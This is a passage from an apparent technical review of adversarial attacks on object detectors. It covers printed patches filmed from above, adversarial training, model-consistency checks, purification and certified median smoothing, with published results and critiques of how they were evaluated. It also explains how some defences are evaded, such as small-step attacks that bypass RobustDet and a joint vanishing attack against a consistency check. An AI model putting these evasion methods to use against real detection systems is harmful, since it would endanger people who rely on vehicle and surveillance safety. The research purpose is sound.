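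Distance has a similar effect, because an object further away covers fewer pixels. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates of up to 100% at two metres and 99% at three metres for clothing with printed patches of 29 by 43 cm. The attack weakened at four metres, where the patches were too small in the image.

### Filming printed patches from above

Aerial tests show that the patch design that works better in digital images can work less well on camera. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patches for car roofs and strips to lay on the ground around a car. In digital images of a side street, the strips reduced YOLOv3's objectness scores by 81% on average, and the roof patches by 71%. On camera, in direct sun, the roof patches reduced the scores of two parked cars by 75% and 72%, while the strips reduced them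 by 57% and 25%. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch keeps its position on the car, whereas strips on the ground depend on precise placement and viewpoint.

Du and colleagues did not film random patches for comparison. In digital images of their other location, a car park, random roof patches alone reduced objectness by 51%. The optimised patches reduced it by 79%, 49% and 25% on the three cars they filmed there. The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, but covering the roof with any patch might explain the two smaller reductions.

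Woo and Lee's results from photographs match those of Du and colleagues in every value, and Woo and Lee credit them in their table, so the paper adds no newer evidence from a camera.

### Camera tests from 2026

In new tests of TriPatch, Yan and colleagues printed the patch at 24 by 24 cm and filmed volunteers at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, from the front and from 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. They report high success from the front and somewhat lower success from the sides, and describe 1.5 metres as far range. Surveillance cameras usually watch people from much further away, and in the clothing tests success had already declined at four metres.

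Zhu, Zhou and colleagues photographed AdvAD patches indoors and outdoors, on vehicles and near people. They claim consistently high success rates but present the camera results only as pictures with detection boxes. These pictures show that the patches can work after printing, but not how often the printed patches fail or how well one computed on one detector works on another.

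## Which defences work, and by how much?

Adversarial training is the most studied defence for object detectors. It trains the detector on perturbed images with their correct boxes and labels. This restores part of the accuracy lost to an attack, but usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Other defences flag perturbed images, clean them before detection, or set a mathematical limit on a perturbation's effect.

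### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small even after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\ \theta,\ y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is a white-box attack on the current weights, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The weights change after every update, so a perturbation that works early in training may fail later, and the attack has to be rerun throughout training. With ten PGD steps per image, each update needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. Faster versions take only one attack step per update.

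### When classification and localisation pull apart

Zhang and Wang adapted adversarial training to detectors in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019). They first measured how the two main parts of a detector's loss, classification and localisation, interact. A single attack step on either loss harmed both classification and box accuracy, because the two tasks share a backbone. However, the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction at individual pixels.

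The two tasks can therefore interfere with each other, as neighbouring faces do in a crowd. An attack on the sum of the losses could be mediocre against both tasks, and a detector trained on the resulting image would learn less than it should.

Zhang and Wang therefore compute two perturbed copies of each training image, one that raises only the classification loss and one that raises only the localisation loss. They train on whichever copy has the higher total loss. The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for SSD with a VGG-16 backbone and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

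| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| Classification attacks only | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% | 28.0% | 43.4% |
| Localisation attacks only | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% | 17.2% | 43.6% |
| Attacks on the total loss | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% | 26.4% | 40.8% |
| The stronger of two copies | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 28.5% | 44.9% |

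Choosing between two copies gave the best result in three of the four attack settings and nearly the best in the other, but it reduced clean mAP by a third. The remaining failures often involved small objects and classes that look alike.

These results only partly fit the explanation. Of the two detectors trained on a single task's attacks, each resisted the attack it hadn't been trained on better than the other detector did. The rule also can't work by finding stronger attacks on the total loss, because an exact search over the whole budget would always find a total loss at least as high as either copy's. If the rule helps, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by making training more stable.

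Two papers from 2021 developed the idea further. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* also keeps one of two copies, after finding that attacks on the total loss worked no better in its training scheme than attacks on the classification loss alone. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* balances the loss across classes so that, in a street scene with twenty cars and one cyclist, the perturbation isn't aimed almost entirely at the cars.

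### Retesting the defences with smaller steps

In their 2023 study of backbones, Li and colleagues retested these methods and found that earlier evaluations had used weak attacks. The PGD steps in those evaluations were as large as the whole budget, so a pixel value that started at its original level could only jump to the edge of its range or back. Li and colleagues used quarter-budget steps, which had done the most damage in their comparison of step sizes. They also computed the gradients through the entire defended detector, which made the attack adaptive, meaning that it was optimised against the defence as well as the original model.

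The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on PASCAL VOC, again with a budget of 8/255. The combined attack weights the classes and raises both losses.

| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Zhang and Wang's rule | 60.0% | 18.2% | 39.7% | 20.7% |
| Class-aware training | 58.2% | 19.1% | 39.8% | 20.8% |
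| Attacks on the total loss | 58.5% | 19.0% | 40.3% | 21.8% |
| Total loss, robust backbone | 69.7% | 32.2% | 51.8% | 34.4% |

All three forms of adversarial training in the middle rows helped by about the same amount. Zhang and Wang's rule had no clear advantage over attacking the total loss, and the same was true on SSD. The gradients may conflict, but accounting for that conflict during training did not produce a more robust detector in this test.

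Another defence, RobustDet, failed completely. It uses a small network to classify images as adversarial or clean, then adjusts the detector's filters accordingly. Its developers claimed an mAP of 41.5% under the classification attack on SSD. When Li and colleagues ran the attack on the published model and changed only the step size, mAP was 0.7%, lower than the 1.3% of an undefended SSD. They found that the small network recognised only large perturbations, so an attack could evade it with a series of small updates.

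Chen, Monteuuis and Petit later built a version of RobustDet on Faster R-CNN for *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. It did somewhat better there. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, mAP was 6.2, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary detector, but clean mAP fell from 30.2 to 19.8. (The paper does not give the IoU threshold for its mAP.)

### Starting from a robust backbone

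The result in the last row of the table comes from changing how training starts. Earlier defences started from the usual backbone, pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs, and used adversarial training only when fine-tuning it for detection. This backbone was vulnerable to attack, and the detection datasets had few images for making it robust. The PASCAL VOC training set has 16,551 images, and adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training.

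Li and colleagues instead start with a backbone that was adversarially trained on ImageNet. They fine-tune the whole detector on attacked images, with a lower learning rate for the backbone so that it keeps its robustness. Other groups have published such backbones, so anyone who reuses one avoids most of the computation in the first stage. To save time in the second stage, they use FreeAT, which recycles gradients so that each weight update doesn't need a new multi-step attack. Training then takes about as much computation as it does for an ordinary detector.

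With attacks on the total loss, the recipe raised Faster R-CNN's mAP under the classification attack from 19.0% to 32.2%, and its clean mAP from 58.5% to 69.7%. Most defences raise one of these scores but lower the other. The gains on SSD were smaller, from 20.7% to 25.2% under attack and from 54.8% to 58.2% on clean images. The recipe also changes the optimiser, so the backbone may not account for the whole gain. Even the best of these detectors lost more than half its mAP under the classification attack.

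In 2026, Winter and colleagues described robust backbones as highly effective, but they started their training experiments from ordinary COCO-trained detectors, so their results do not independently confirm this.

### Training on images from published attacks

Winter and colleagues asked which published attacks produce the best training images. They perturbed the PASCAL VOC 2007 training images with the attacks from their benchmark, then fine-tuned YOLOv3 on the results for 50 passes through the data and Faster R-CNN for 20. This fine-tuning is simpler than solving the min-max problem because the perturbations stay fixed while the weights change.

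The table shows YOLOv3's mAP at an IoU of 0.5. The OSFD test images came from YOLOv3.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD | EBAD, ε = 50 | CAA, ε = 30 | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original detector) | 75.8% | 6.6% | 18.1% | 6.0% | 63.7% |
| Clean images | 75.8% | 8.3% | 28.1% | 17.1% | 63.9% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 69.1% | 53.5% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7% | 49.4% | 66.0% | 66.8% | 64.7% |
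| Phantom Sponges | 74.1% | 27.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 73.0% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0% | 68.9% | 64.8% | 69.6% | 67.4% |

Compared with fine-tuning on clean images, training on OSFD images raised mAP under OSFD from 8.3% to 69.1% and lowered clean mAP by only 2.3 points. The detector did recover objects, since the share of labelled objects whose most confident well-placed box had the right class rose from 22% to 78%. Training on Phantom Sponges helped much less against the other attacks, as one might expect from a single pattern repeated on every image.

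Training on OSFD images left the detector weak against strong EBAD perturbations. Replacing a quarter of those images with EBAD ones raised mAP under EBAD from 53.5% to 64.8% and barely changed it under OSFD. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to combining different kinds of attack, but much of it probably came from adding the test attack to the training set. The results under CAA are better evidence for their explanation, because the mixture beat both OSFD and EBAD alone even though no CAA images were used in training. However, this is a modest test of generalisation, since CAA and EBAD are both mislabelling attacks computed on the same surrogates.

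On Faster R-CNN, the gains were similar but clean mAP fell more. Training on OSFD images raised mAP under OSFD from 3.6% to 67.4%, while clean mAP fell from 80.4% to 74.5%. Training on CAA images gave only 38.0% mAP under OSFD.

Winter and colleagues also tried mixing clean images into the training sets and concluded that using only perturbed images is probably more efficient. This was clearly true for CAA training on YOLOv3. With 25% perturbed images instead of 100%, mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%, for a gain of 2 points on clean images. The choice is less obvious for OSFD training on Faster R-CNN, where the same change gained 3.3 points on clean images and lost 9.4 under attack. Small differences in these results may be noise, since a YOLOv3 trained on half OSFD and half clean images scored lower on clean images than one trained only on OSFD (71.8% against 73.5%).

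### Were the attacks recomputed?

A fair test of an adversarially trained detector uses perturbations computed against its new weights. Winter and colleagues write that they tested the trained detectors on the same set of attacks as in their benchmark, and do not mention recomputing the perturbations. Their results suggest that they reused the old ones.

The clearest sign that the perturbations were not recomputed for the retrained detectors is that the OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scored 73.9% under CAA at ε = 10, higher than its 73.5% on clean images. An attack computed on its current weights should not improve accuracy. The detector also scored about the same under OSFD perturbations from YOLOv3 (69.1%) and from Faster R-CNN (69.8%), although a white-box attack normally does far more damage than a transferred one. Even fine-tuning on clean images, which teaches no resistance to attacks, raised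 mAP under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to training images that better match the test set, but perturbations fitted to the weights from before fine-tuning would also explain it.

The 69.1% therefore doesn't show that the detector would resist an attacker who adapts. It also can't be compared with the 32.2% that Li and colleagues measured, because they attacked each defended detector directly. The results are more relevant to an attacker who can't adapt, such as someone who has posted perturbed photographs online. That person can't update the copies a collector has already downloaded, but the collector can retrain a detector on similar perturbations at any time.

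### Checking whether two models agree

A system can also try to recognise perturbed images and reject them. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit run two models on each image, an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which draws an outline around each object. On a clean image, the boxes and outlines should mostly match, but a perturbation computed on one model is likely to affect the other differently.

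A match requires sufficient overlap, for example an IoU above 0.5, and the same label. With M matches, N_det objects from the detector and N_seg from the segmentation model, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N_det and M/N_seg, which simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

Suppose the detector finds ten objects in a street scene, the segmentation model finds eight, and seven match. The score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack leaves the detector with one correct box and doesn't affect the segmentation model, the score falls to 2/9, or 0.22. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the first image and flag the second.

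Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested 30 pairs made from six detectors and five segmentation models, all fine-tuned on driving images. They attacked each model on 1,000 images, using PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 16/255. They measured each pair's AUC, the probability that a random clean image gets a higher consistency score than a random perturbed one, which would be 50% by guessing. Every pair scored above 85%, and most scored above 95%.

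The best pairs, at 99.9%, had similar designs and similar ResNet backbones. This is surprising, because attacks transfer well between such models. A perturbation computed on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 cut the mAP of Mask R-CNN with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models detected different numbers of nonexistent objects, with different sizes and labels, so their outputs rarely matched. They also agreed closely on clean images, which made the drop in agreement easier to see.

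In the same tests, attacks also transferred between depths of the same backbone. The Faster R-CNN perturbation cut the mAP of a version with a ResNet-101 backbone from 30.3 to 7.5, but cut that of a version with a Swin-T backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0. A perturbation from RetinaNet with ResNet-50 transferred better across backbones, cutting the mAP of RetinaNet with PVT, a transformer backbone, from 29.8 to 7.5.

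The defence works less well against fainter perturbations, which disturb the outputs less. The 99.9% figure comes from a perturbation budget twice the common 8/255. Even with a high AUC, false alarms can be frequent. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a camera running at 25 frames per second would trigger one every four seconds on average. Flagging an image also doesn't locate the pedestrian, so the system needs another way to respond.

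In a road test, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit printed a perturbed stop sign and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it and the system logged an alert. This shows that the check can run on a car's hardware, but the test used only one sign, optimised against just one of the two models.

### An attacker who targets both models

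An attacker who knows about the check can include it in the attack. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit first tried a joint attack, which raises the losses of both models at once. They then added a term that rewards agreement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-\beta)\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}}\right)$$

Here 𝓛_con measures the similarity between the two models' candidate objects before NMS, and β sets how much weight the attacker gives to agreement between the models. The table shows average results. The clean scores match those of the pair RetinaNet with PVT and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50, which was not one of the study's best.

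| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Joint, with agreement term | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The attacker disabled both models and raised the consistency score fivefold compared with an attack on the detector alone, but the score was still well below the score for clean images. With β at 0.995, the AUC was 0.95. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a better attack. The attack's agreement term compares candidates before NMS, whereas the defence compares final outputs, and Chen, Monteuuis and Petit acknowledge that the loss could be improved.

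They also did not report a joint vanishing attack, which may be the most serious threat to this defence. Their attacks raise the full loss, which tends to fill the output with false objects, and it is hard to make two models produce the same false objects. An attacker who wants to hide objects only has to remove every detection from both models' outputs. The consistency score is then 0/0, and the outputs are the same as for an empty road. A system that accepts empty roads would have to accept the attacked image too, unless it had other evidence that objects were there.

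### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the detector. JPEG compression and resizing can do this by accident, and a network can also be trained to do it. Winter and colleagues describe one such defence, in which an encoder maps clean and perturbed images to similar features and a decoder rebuilds a clean-looking image from them. They give no accuracy figures for it. They list purification with generative models, already used for classifiers, as future work for detectors. As the RobustDet example shows, any purification defence needs testing against an attacker who computes gradients through both the purifier and the detector.

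### Certifying how far a box can move

Every result so far depends on which attacks the researchers tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) presented median smoothing, which they believed to be the first certified defence for object detectors. It works with an existing detector without retraining.

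Let f(x) be the position of a box's left edge in image x. Median smoothing adds random Gaussian noise G with standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the detector on each noisy copy, and reports the median position. To see how far an attacker can move this median, choose any position t and let q be the probability that a noisy prediction is at t or to its left:

$$q(x) = \mathbb{P}\left[f(x+G) \le t\right]$$

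An attacker who adds δ shifts the centre of the noise by a distance of ‖δ‖₂. If that distance is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the attacked image look much like those of the clean image, so q can't change much. In the worst case, the prediction flips at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, which gives the limit

$$\Phi^{-1}(q(x+\delta)) \ \ge\ \Phi^{-1}(q(x)) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}$$

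where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now choose t so that q(x) = Φ(ε/σ). For any δ shorter than ε, the right-hand side is at least ε/σ − ε/σ = 0, so q(x + δ) is at least Φ(0), or one half. At least half of the noisy predictions on the attacked image are therefore still at t or to its left, so the median can't move to the right of t. The same argument in the other direction gives a limit on the left, at the percentile Φ(−ε/σ).

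Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ = 1.44. Φ(1.44) is about 0.925, so the attacked median must lie between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the noisy predictions on the original image. If those percentiles are 196 and 207 pixels, no perturbation within the budget can move the left edge outside that range. In practice the limits are slightly wider, because the percentiles are estimated from a finite sample. A mean would give a much weaker guarantee, since a few very wrong predictions can shift it far, and it could also place a box halfway between two objects.

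The method repeats this for all four edges and for the label, then finds the worst box the limits allow. For example, if every edge of a correct 100-by-200-pixel box could move ten pixels either way, the worst box would be 80 by 180, with an IoU of 0.72. Chiang and colleagues certify a box if its worst-case IoU with the real object exceeds 0.5 and its label cannot change.

Detectors return lists of varying length, so the third box in one noisy copy may mark a different object from the third box in the next. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sort each group by location and fill missing entries with infinity. If an object disappears in too many noisy copies, one of its limits becomes infinite and it gets no certificate, so the guarantee also covers vanishing attacks.

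### What the guarantee costs

The table shows average precision at an IoU of 0.5 on 5,000 COCO images. Certified precision is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack with an L2 norm below 0.36.

| Detector | Original | Smoothed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's accuracy by about a third even without an attack, and Chiang and colleagues could guarantee very little of the remaining accuracy under attack. Both results were obtained using a network that removes most of the noise before detection. Without that network, the smoothed YOLOv3 scored 9.49% and the certified score was 0.44%.

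The smoothed detector may resist attacks much better than it is guaranteed to. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it with DAG, recall fell by only 1.1%. However, they estimated each gradient from just five noisy copies, so a more careful attack might have done more damage.

The method also runs the detector 2,000 times per image. A detector that normally takes 30 milliseconds per image would need a minute, which is far too slow for a car or a live camera.

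The certified limit is also very small. Assuming pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 0.36 spread evenly over a 416 by 416 pixel image changes each value by about an eighth of one level out of 255. Changing every value by 8/255, a common attack size, gives an L2 norm of 22.6, about 63 times the certified limit. The guarantee doesn't cover most of the attacks researchers test.

The L2 guarantee is even less useful against patches. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of 1, nearly three times the limit. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels that changes each of its 30,000 values by 0.5 has a norm of about 87. A guarantee against patches therefore needs to limit the patch's area instead of the total change.

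Chiang and colleagues left patches to future work. Winter and colleagues describe two later certified defences against them. DetectorGuard uses a robust classifier to scan the image for objects that a patch may have hidden from the detector. ObjectSeeker masks out the patch without prior information about its location or appearance. Their guarantees don't cover a faint perturbation spread over the whole image.
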